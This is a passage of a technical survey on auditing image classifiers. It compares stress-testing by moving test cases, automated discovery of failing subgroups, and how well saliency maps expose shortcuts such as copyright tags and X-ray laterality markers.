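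An association is enough for some purposes. A park service that wants to forecast the error rate in a snowier region doesn't need to know which of two correlated variables the network uses, as long as they are correlated in the same way there. Knowing which one it uses becomes important when someone plans to change one of the variables.

### Moving the cases instead

Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes keep the weights equal and change the cases themselves. Like entropic projection, their method finds the population closest to the original that has the required mean, but it measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest possible sum of the squared distances that cases move when one population is turned into the other.

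If the analyst wants the average of some function Φ to equal t, each case y moves to the point x that minimises

‖x − y‖² − λ Φ(x)

where the constant λ is chosen so that the new average is t. If Φ is simply the value of one variable, setting the derivative to zero shows that the variable changes by λ/2 in every case. Since the mean has to rise from its current value m to t, the solution is

new value = old value + (t − m)

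Every case moves by the same amount, and its other variables don't change. Squaring the distances leads to this result, because one long move then adds more to the total than several short moves of the same combined length.

In the toy test set, raising the mean background brightness from 1.5 to 2 changes the values from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The network predicts "wolf" when the background is brighter than 1.4, so it now predicts "wolf" for three of the four images, up from two. The table compares the two methods, starting from 50% in each row.

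| Change | "Wolf" after re-weighting | "Wolf" after moving the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean background brightness from 1.5 to 2 | 70% | 75% |
| Mean recorded snow depth from 1.5 to 2 | 70% | 50% |
| Mean animal brightness from 0.5 to 1.5 | Impossible | 100% |

Moving the cases shows, correctly, that the recorded depth has no effect on the network. It also shows that the network responds to the animal's brightness. Re-weighting can't show this because all four animals are equally bright. Moving the cases can also take them outside the range of the data, and one background now has a brightness of 3.5.

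The drawback is that the cases are no longer real. To shift a variable's mean, the new formula changes that variable and leaves the others alone, which Bachoc and colleagues, including Loubes, had advised against. For example, adding five years to everyone's age leaves their education and working hours unchanged, and makes the oldest person in the data five years older. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes argue that the Wasserstein distance keeps the new population plausible, but it only measures how far the cases have moved, so it doesn't ensure that people like the new ones exist.

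### Brighter clothes

For images, Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes take Φ to be the average brightness, and the solution adds the same constant to every pixel of every image. They tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes, using a convolutional network with a test accuracy of 91%. They clipped any pixel value that fell outside the valid range.

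Darkening the pictures had little effect, but the strongest brightening changed almost 20% of the predicted labels. The model predicted "sandal" and "sneaker" less often, and "ankle boot", "bag" and "trouser" more often. The developers suggest that a bag's handle and the gap between trouser legs are easier to see in a brighter picture.

The results don't establish that explanation, because the curves show how often the network predicted each class, not how often it was right. Each class makes up a tenth of the collection, so if the share of "bag" predictions rises above a tenth, some of them must be mistakes. Brightening also turns the pictures' black backgrounds grey, and the network had never seen grey backgrounds in training. Darkening leaves the backgrounds black because of the clipping. Some of the difference between brightening and darkening may therefore have the same cause as the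 fall in accuracy on blanked photographs.

Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes compared their method with entropic projection on the income data. Education had the greatest influence under both methods. As the average age rose, the share of predicted high incomes kept rising under entropic projection, but peaked around middle age under the new method. They call the peak more realistic. Both curves may be correct, because entropic projection compares populations that differ in age and whatever goes with it, while the new method changes only people's ages.

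Moving cases also takes more computation than re-weighting them, because the model has to process the whole test set again for each of the 21 stress levels, whereas re-weighting reuses the original predictions. A bigger obstacle is that the true labels may no longer apply. A brightened photograph of a sandal still shows a sandal, so an analyst could reasonably keep its label and calculate an error rate, but nobody knows whether a person would still earn more than $50,000 after five more years of education. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes therefore report how predictions change and give no error rates for the moved cases.

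## Finding subgroups that nobody has named

Re-weighting a test set can show how errors change with snow only if someone has recorded which photographs contain snow. It can also miss a fault if someone has recorded the wrong variable. Suppose 10% of the snowy photographs and 10% of the others contain fog, and the wolf classifier gets half of the foggy ones in each group wrong and all the rest right. The error rate is 5% with snow and 5% without, so the curve for snow is flat and doesn't reveal the errors in fog.

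Risser and colleagues regard unnamed subgroups as normal in industrial image analysis, where, unlike with sex or ethnicity, no law or convention specifies which variables to check. Metadata such as the location or sensor type can sometimes stand in for the missing variable, but otherwise the variable exists only as a pattern in the images.

Researchers look for such groups in two main ways. They can compute a heatmap for every image and sort the heatmaps by similarity, or they can search for weights on the test cases that make the network's average error as high as possible.

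### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, wanted to check a classifier on a whole dataset without having experts look through thousands of heatmaps. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), starts by computing a map for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation. This passes the class score back through the network, and each neuron j divides its share R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

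R_i = sum over j of R_j × z_ij / z_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. If a neuron's share is 2 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 3, those inputs receive 0.5 and 1.5. The pixel values therefore add up to the score.

The next step is to shrink the maps to the same small size and shape, which makes them easier to compare. Spectral clustering then links each map to the maps most like it, and divides the maps into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each map's total link strength on the diagonal and minus the strength of each link elsewhere. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no links to one another. For example, four maps that form two separate pairs, with links of strength 1, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real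 groups are rarely completely separate, so the first few eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a large jump after them suggests how many groups there are. Finally, a person looks at the maps in each cluster and works out what they have in common.

### Copyright tags and blue borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, which contains 9,963 images. They used a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier. Its maps fell into four clusters. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two centred on a copyright tag in the corner, which appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting out the tag made the "horse" prediction much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

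These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps, especially since layer-wise relevance propagation is one of the methods that failed the weight randomisation test. The team had already noticed the tag in individual maps, so the result shows only that SpRAy can find a known fault.

SpRAy found a new cue in a neural network trained on similar photographs. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes. The team had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. After finding it with SpRAy, they padded the images differently, and the network's output changed strongly.

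SpRAy can find a shortcut even if the network makes no mistakes on the test set, because it groups images by what the classifier relied on. A search for high error rates would miss such a shortcut. But the clusters don't show which cues are legitimate, so a person has to decide whether, for example, a hurdle is acceptable evidence for a horse.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets. It uses the results of the spectral analysis to plot every map as a point on a two-dimensional chart, so a person can look for clusters by eye.

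### Cues that have no fixed place

Because SpRAy compares maps position by position, it works best when a cue consistently appears in the same place. In the two-pixel network, the image (0.5, 2), with snow on the right, has the integrated gradients map (0.25, 2). If the snow is on the left, the image is (2, 0.5) and the map is (2, 0.25). The network relies on the snow in both images, but the larger value is in a different position in each map. A similar difference in position probably explains why the copyright tag produced two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

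A property of the whole image, such as fog, a colour cast or a slight blur, is harder still. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of, so it may highlight a bird whether the network relies on the bird's colour or its shape.

SpRAy doesn't always fail on such cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) coloured half the handwritten zeros in a dataset red, and the maps formed two clear clusters, one for recognition by colour and one by shape. However, maps of centred digits are unusually easy to compare.

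### The Spotlight

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, don't use heatmaps. They start from a network's last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation. Images that the network treats as similar tend to have similar representations. The Spotlight searches among the representations for a region where the network does badly.

It needs only the representation x_i and the loss ℓ_i of each test case. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. The weight of case i depends on its distance from a centre μ:

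k_i = max(1 − τ × ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

A case at the centre has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero further away. A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The search chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss

(sum over i of k_i ℓ_i) / (sum over i of k_i)

on the condition that the weights add up to at least S. As in entropic projection, the network stays fixed and only the weights of the test cases change, but nobody has to name a variable.

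The minimum size S strongly affects what the spotlight finds. In the two-pixel network, an image's representation is the pair of means m1 and m2. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, the four test images have losses of 0.51, 0.51, 1.04 and 0.18, with an average of 0.56. With S = 1, the spotlight can put all its weight on the third image and reach a weighted average loss of 1.04, but this reveals only a single mistake. With S = 2, other images must supply at least half of the weight, so the weighted average can't exceed 0.78. d'Eon and colleagues found that very small spotlights had no visible theme and very large ones included too much. They chose 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for text and film ratings.

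The method finds further problem areas by reducing each case's loss in proportion to the weight it has just received, then searching again. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The team trained a network to predict perceived gender from FairFace, a set of 100,000 face photographs. The first five spotlights mostly contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search had no access to the age and race labels, and the dataset has no label for profile views. In a model that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it was trained only on English. Listing the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this, since most of those were mislabelled.

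Results on chest X-rays were less clear. The spotlights picked out images with the letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both groups were easy to see among the worst individual errors. The team lacked the knowledge of radiology to interpret the other groups.

The method can only find groups whose members are close together in the model's representation. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that has learned to recognise land and water instead of birds. Its representation would mostly encode backgrounds, so no spotlight could concentrate on one type of bird. They warn that finding nothing doesn't prove that a model has no systematic errors.

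### False alarms

Anyone who searches enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. If a network is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of image, a group of ten images has about a 7% chance of containing three or more mistakes. Among a hundred such groups, about seven will appear to have an error rate of at least 30%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) therefore corrects for multiple testing when searching tabular data for problem groups.

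A search that favours high losses can also exaggerate how often a network fails, and more data does not solve this problem. If a network recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people, the search may return only the 10% that the network got wrong, which suggests that the network fails on every photograph of this kind. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use this example to argue that researchers shouldn't judge a search by the error rate of the groups it returns.

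Instead, they created networks with known faults. They drew simple pictures of shapes and mislabelled every training picture in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle, so that the networks learned to fail on them. They then ran four search methods on 100 such set-ups and repeated the experiment on photographs, using more lenient scoring. The table shows the share of the known groups that each method found and, for the drawings, the share of its reported groups that were false.

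| Method | Drawings: found | Drawings: false | Photographs: found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The Spotlight found most of the faults in the drawings but few of those in the photographs. PlaneSpot, the team's own method, compresses the representations to two dimensions before clustering them. It still missed half of the faults in the photographs. The team could not calculate false alarms for the photographs, because a network trained on real images may have faults that nobody planted. All four methods did worse when a network had several faults instead of one.

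Even when a group is a good one, someone still has to describe what its pictures have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The team then tested each description on other photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object.

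Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from PlaneSpot and 35% for random samples of errors, and only Domino was significantly better than the random samples. A clear theme didn't make a description more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. The three students who saw each group all agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases. Descriptions therefore need to be tested on new pictures before anyone acts on them.

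### A comparison from 2026

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on four datasets with known problem groups, such as landbirds photographed against water and cats photographed outdoors. For each known group, it took the ten most typical members of every group a method found and recorded the highest share that belonged to the known group. The table gives the average share for one of the three network types tested. K-means is a standard clustering method that ignores errors.

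| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA faces | MetaShift pets | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The Spotlight did no better than K-means. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone doesn't separate one kind of failure from another. The measure may also understate the Spotlight's performance, because it counts a spotlight on a real fault as a miss if the fault is outside the list of known groups. The known groups also don't consist only of errors, since the networks correctly classified about 80% of the landbirds on water.

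CB-SLICE, the team's own method, has the best or nearly the best score in every column, but it requires a network that first predicts concepts people have named, such as "medium size", and then computes the class from them. The method finds the concepts that most affect the output and clusters the network's mistakes by its predictions for those concepts. In these tests, the list of concepts included the attributes that defined the known groups, such as the background behind a bird. The high scores therefore show how well CB-SLICE finds combinations of recorded attributes, and it would have much more trouble finding a cue that isn't on the list.

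### The worst group of a given size

Checking recorded attributes one at a time can also miss serious faults. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) reports that, in data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, a model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. Its method therefore calculates the worst performance a model could have on any group that makes up at least a share α of the population.

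Let Z be the recorded attributes and r(Z) the average loss of all cases with those attributes. A group Q qualifies if the population P is a mixture

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α

where Q′ is everyone else. The worst-case loss W(α) is the highest average of r(Z) over all qualifying groups, which is the average over the worst share α of the population. Finance uses the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure large losses. It can also be written as

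W(α) = min over η of [η + (1/α) × average of max(r(Z) − η, 0)]

This avoids a search through every possible group, because only the single number η has to vary.

For example, a set of 100 photographs might include 20 snowy ones, with error rates of 30% on those and 5% on the rest. The result depends on whether Z records only the snow or identifies each photograph.

| Minimum group size | Z records snow | Z identifies each photograph |
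|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 100% |

The last figure is useless, because the "group" is just the ten photographs that the network got wrong. Grouping by meaningful attributes prevents this, but someone has to record those attributes. Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find the smallest group size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the limit is an error rate of 15%, the smallest group size in the middle column is 50%.

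With many attributes, few cases share the same values, so r(Z) has to be estimated. The method trains a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from Z, averages that model's highest predictions on the rest, and corrects for its errors.

On the records of 4,788 warfarin patients, a simple linear model did as well as three more complex ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for all four models, the loss on that 5% was up to six times the average loss.

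In another test, the team compared four networks that identify land use in satellite images, all with an accuracy of about 60%. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on CLIP, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images taken several years later, the CLIP network was the most accurate, with 56% against 51% to 53% for the others, and 38% against 31% to 33% on images from Africa. The worst-case losses, computed only on the older images, had predicted this. Still, this is one comparison of four networks, and researchers already knew that CLIP models perform well in new conditions.

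### Which subgroups moved the average

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a change that has already happened, such as a bank's model approving more loans than it used to. The method divides the change in the model's average prediction among subgroups defined by the branches of a decision tree.

Suppose a tree predicts "wolf" with probability 0.1 for photographs without snow, 0.5 for snow by day and 0.9 for snow at night. In the old population, 20% of photographs are snowy and half of those are night shots. In the new one, 60% are snowy and a quarter of those are night shots. The average prediction rises from 0.22 to 0.40.

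Changing the share of snowy photographs raises the average by 0.24 when this change comes first, and by 0.20 when it comes after the change in the share of night shots. ShapShift uses Shapley values, which average over the possible orders, so it attributes +0.22 to the snow and −0.04 to the night shots. These add up to the total change of 0.18.

The second quantity is a conditional probability, the share of snowy photographs that were taken at night. Bewley and colleagues use conditional probabilities because each can change independently. If they used the share of all photographs that are both snowy and taken at night, raising it would force some other share to fall, and the result would depend on which share fell.

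For a model made of many trees, the method analyses each tree separately and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a new tree to analyse. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the average prediction was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those from that month. The best tree left 0.4% of this change unexplained, while the worst left 31.2%. The best tree attributed most of the change to a larger share of cases with low values for a feature called normal nucleoli.

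The main experiment covered hundreds of real differences between populations in US census data. Bewley and colleagues report that ShapShift's explanations were simple and almost complete for both tree models and neural networks, and that it balanced simplicity and completeness better than adapted versions of earlier methods. But a nearly complete explanation may not be the only one, because a tree with different branches would divide the same change among different subgroups. The changes in predictions that ShapShift explains are also not necessarily errors, and it can build subgroups only from recorded columns.

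### A blue veil over satellite images

Risser and colleagues had no such column for the bluish haze in the EuroSAT satellite images. The haze comes from unusual atmospheric conditions and becomes obvious when software converts the satellite's 13 colour bands into an ordinary colour picture.

The team found the blue veil through influence estimates, which approximate how much each training image affects the trained network. They trained a small network and looked at the 25 most influential images, seven of which had the veil. About 3% of all the images have it, so a random selection of 25 would contain fewer than one on average.

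A person still had to notice what the seven images had in common. The team then converted all the images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, which makes the veil stand out, and applied spectral clustering. SpRAy uses the same kind of clustering, but on heatmaps instead of images. The three resulting clusters were ordinary images, images with large dark rivers, and images with the blue veil, which had the higher error rate.

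The team found this group with influence estimates and clustering, not re-weighting. Re-weighting the training loss had also done little to fix the fault, but training for longer helped. The error on veiled images kept falling long after the error on ordinary ones had levelled off, so stopping when the overall error levelled off, as is usual, had cut the training short. Good results on the veiled images took about three times as many passes through the training data. The team could see this only because the clustering had already separated out the veiled images.

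## Can the methods reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow to recognize wolves can compute the "wolf" maps for photographs with snow and check whether they highlight the snow. Without that suspicion, they have to notice the problem in whatever pictures are at hand. Much of the disagreement about whether explanations expose shortcuts comes from confusing these two tasks.

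The choice of pictures matters because each map describes only one image. For the image (0.5, 2), the two-pixel network's integrated gradients with a black baseline are (0.25, 2), so the snow stands out. Without snow, the image might be (0.5, 0.5), and the map would be (0.25, 0.25). The network's second filter responds only above a brightness of 1, so this map would be the same if the filter didn't exist. If the animal is a wolf, the network wrongly predicts "husky" because the snow is missing, and the map doesn't show this.

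### Doctors, nurses and faces

In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested whether explanations track the strength of a known bias. They trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses. In the first network's training pictures, all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women. The other four networks were trained on different proportions, up to the complete reverse.

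They then examined 200 Grad-CAM maps per network, 50 each for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. They counted a map as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear, rather than features such as clothing or a stethoscope. The table compares these counts with the gap in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two jobs. The last column gives the gap in error rates for only the pictures whose maps showed bias.

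| Men among doctors in training (and women among nurses) | Accuracy gap (points) | Maps showing bias | Error gap among those maps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 59.6 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 15.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 10.8 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 17.6 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 39.3 |

The balanced network had the fewest maps showing bias, but the difference could be due to chance. An engineer with only one network couldn't tell whether 19% was a lot. The last column follows the accuracy gap much better, but calculating it requires each person's gender and actual job, and anyone who has those can calculate the accuracy gap directly.

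Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations can detect only very strong biases. When they trained a network with both a gender bias and a jersey-colour bias, most maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which made the effect of gender hard to estimate. They also had to decide in advance which features counted as signs of bias, so even the positive results concern a bias they already suspected.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

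A medical study comes closer to discovering an unsuspected shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as several published systems. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 others came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

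To find out why, the team computed expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the bottom corners, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. The markers differed in style between the two sources.

The team then edited the images to test these findings. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds much less. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the odds sharply.

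The maps highlighted specific cues, and the edits confirmed that the networks used them. But the team already had good reason to look for a shortcut, because performance had dropped at new hospitals and an earlier study had found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia.

A finer map can help reveal small objects. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM and pixel gradients both highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The pixel-gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

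### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested post hoc explanations on the harder task of revealing a shortcut the user doesn't suspect. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

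The team planted one of three cues (a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training pictures of a single class. The pictures were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check that a network had learned the cue, the team added it to pictures the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, they called the network a spurious model. For normal models, less than 10% of predictions switched, whichever cue was added.

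They tested three types of explanation:

- Four kinds of pixel map: gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a concept that the user defines.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

They compared the pixel maps using structural similarity (SSIM), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. An ideal map of a spurious model would mark only the tag. The table gives the results for tags on hand X-rays.

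| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal models, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

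The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspected tag. The second shows that they can also raise false alarms, because maps of normal models tended to mark the tag too. For the dog photographs, the normal models' gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious models' were (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, unless the user also checks what happens when the tag is removed.

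The last row represents a user who has only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The similarity scores (SSIM) alone don't establish this, since most are low, so the two models' maps differed. But noise alone can lower the scores, and the user has no normal model for comparison.

None of the pixel maps reliably revealed the blurred background. When the user tested for each cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. Influence functions picked out more training images with the cue when the test image also had it, so the user still had to choose a test image that contained it.

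The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among those who hadn't been warned about possible cues, the median rating for spurious models was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV users rejected the models, with a median rating of 2.

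The experiments did not include class activation maps, so they leave open how well those maps would have done.

### Signs that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) criticises these measures and offers a partial reply. It compares ideal heatmaps with pure noise in a simple test with a striped cue. The noise scored 0.965 and the ideal maps 1.000 on the measure in the table's first row, so a high score could be almost meaningless.

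Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the explained network relies on a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

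The networks identified shapes in two collections of simple artificial images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients. The "unrelated" columns include only images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class.

| Cue | dSprites: all | dSprites: unrelated | 3dshapes: all | 3dshapes: unrelated |
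|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut even when the cue is absent from the image. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in the unrelated 3dshapes maps, although the classifier was almost always right.

These results don't overturn the earlier finding about people. The cue was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had been trained on 70 networks with the same cue. An engineer who has only one network and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples, and an engineer who could produce them would already know which cue to test. Still, the results suggest that better tools might extract more from heatmaps than people can.

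### Heat on an empty corner

Later experiments give mixed results on images without the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a planted red patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. On one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and did not reveal the patch. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training image, and then to the pixels that mattered in that image, revealed it.

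The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a network trained with a planted marker. When the marker was present, the hottest point fell on its position in 96% of pixel saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. The figures were 56% and 92% when the marker was absent. A user who saw the same empty spot highlighted in picture after picture would have reason to investigate, even without knowing about the marker. This depends on the cue appearing in a regular position.

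Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, look for shortcuts without specifying them in advance. They combine four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and measure the share of positive attribution for the target class that falls on the two target-class photographs. A random map would average 50%. Across several networks and datasets, Grad-CAM averaged between 79% and 97%, SmoothGrad between 50% and 58%, and integrated gradients between 50% and 69%.

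To find faults, researchers made mosaics from pairs of classes and inspected the pairs with the lowest Grad-CAM scores. The heatmap for "peacock" partly highlighted a round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. In another pair, the network had difficulty detecting evidence for "classroom" in pictures without tables. These are plausible discoveries, and nobody had to suspect eyespots or tables beforehand. But unlike DeGrave and colleagues with the X-ray markers, the researchers did not edit the photographs to confirm them.

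A shortcut may also affect so few images that a user never views a saliency map that shows it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled segments and tabulates the average saliency of each. The tables revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. The segment labels also name the highlighted region, if the segmentation software can recognise the cue.

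### Four kinds of cue

What each family can show depends on the kind of cue.

| Cue | Pixel gradients | Class activation maps | Re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in one place | Can mark it if it is in the image | Can mark its area, but may miss a very small tag | Needs a record of which images have the tag |
| A texture, blur or noise across the image | Show where the network responds, but not to what | The same, more coarsely | Needs a measurement, which software can often provide |
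| The scanner or hospital | Can mark visible traces, but may miss subtle ones | The same, more coarsely | Needs the source of each image |
| Sex, age or ethnicity | Can mark related parts of the body | The same, more coarsely | Needs the attribute for each person |

Heatmaps are best at revealing shortcuts such as tags, because the location of the heat is nearly enough to identify the tag. If the shortcut is a blurred background, heat on the background could equally mean that the network relies on the scenery rather than the blur. Tong and Kagal expect biases from lighting or image quality to go unnoticed because people look for an object.

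A map can be misleading if it highlights only the most obvious sign of which scanner or hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two main hospitals. Class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would probably not solve the problem, because in a sample of 100 X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells in the map's grid were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

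Breaking the results down by hospital showed the effect on diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from one hospital and 1.2% from the other. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. Much of the network's apparent skill could therefore come from recognising the hospital. The breakdown needs no heatmap, but it doesn't show which features of the image reveal the hospital.

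Even hospital records may not be detailed enough to reveal a shortcut. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in one hospital's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. The team had to look through the images by hand to find that the departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

Demographic cues can be equally hard to see. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare Grad-CAM maps from three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts the patient's sex, and one trained for the same task as the first but on data balanced by sex. They rank image regions by average heat for each network, then measure how closely the first two rankings agree beyond what the third explains.

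For networks that relied strongly on sex as a shortcut, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. As the training data became more balanced, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose and the correlation fell, approaching zero on chest X-rays and becoming negative on faces. The team suggests that the sex cue is spread across the X-rays but concentrated in particular parts of the face.

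The method can locate a cue that people can't see, but it needs images that are roughly aligned and labelled by sex. A follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), groups images with similar shortcut maps, because one average map can hide several patterns. The groups have different error rates, which helps an auditor decide which images to inspect first. The follow-up method also requires a recorded attribute, so it locates suspected shortcuts more precisely but doesn't find unsuspected ones.

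### Maps and error rates on the same fault

In the existing direct comparisons, the researchers knew the fault in advance. They used ordinary subgroup tables instead of entropic projection, but this choice makes little difference for a cue that is either present or absent.

In the textbook's experiment, the network with the marker shortcut was 98.0% accurate on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones. A normal network scored 83.5% and 86.5%. If marked images get about 62% of the weight, both networks average about 85% accuracy, which hides the fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* warns that this is a common problem, because test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. The separate accuracies show how much the marker affects the network, and the maps show where the marker is.

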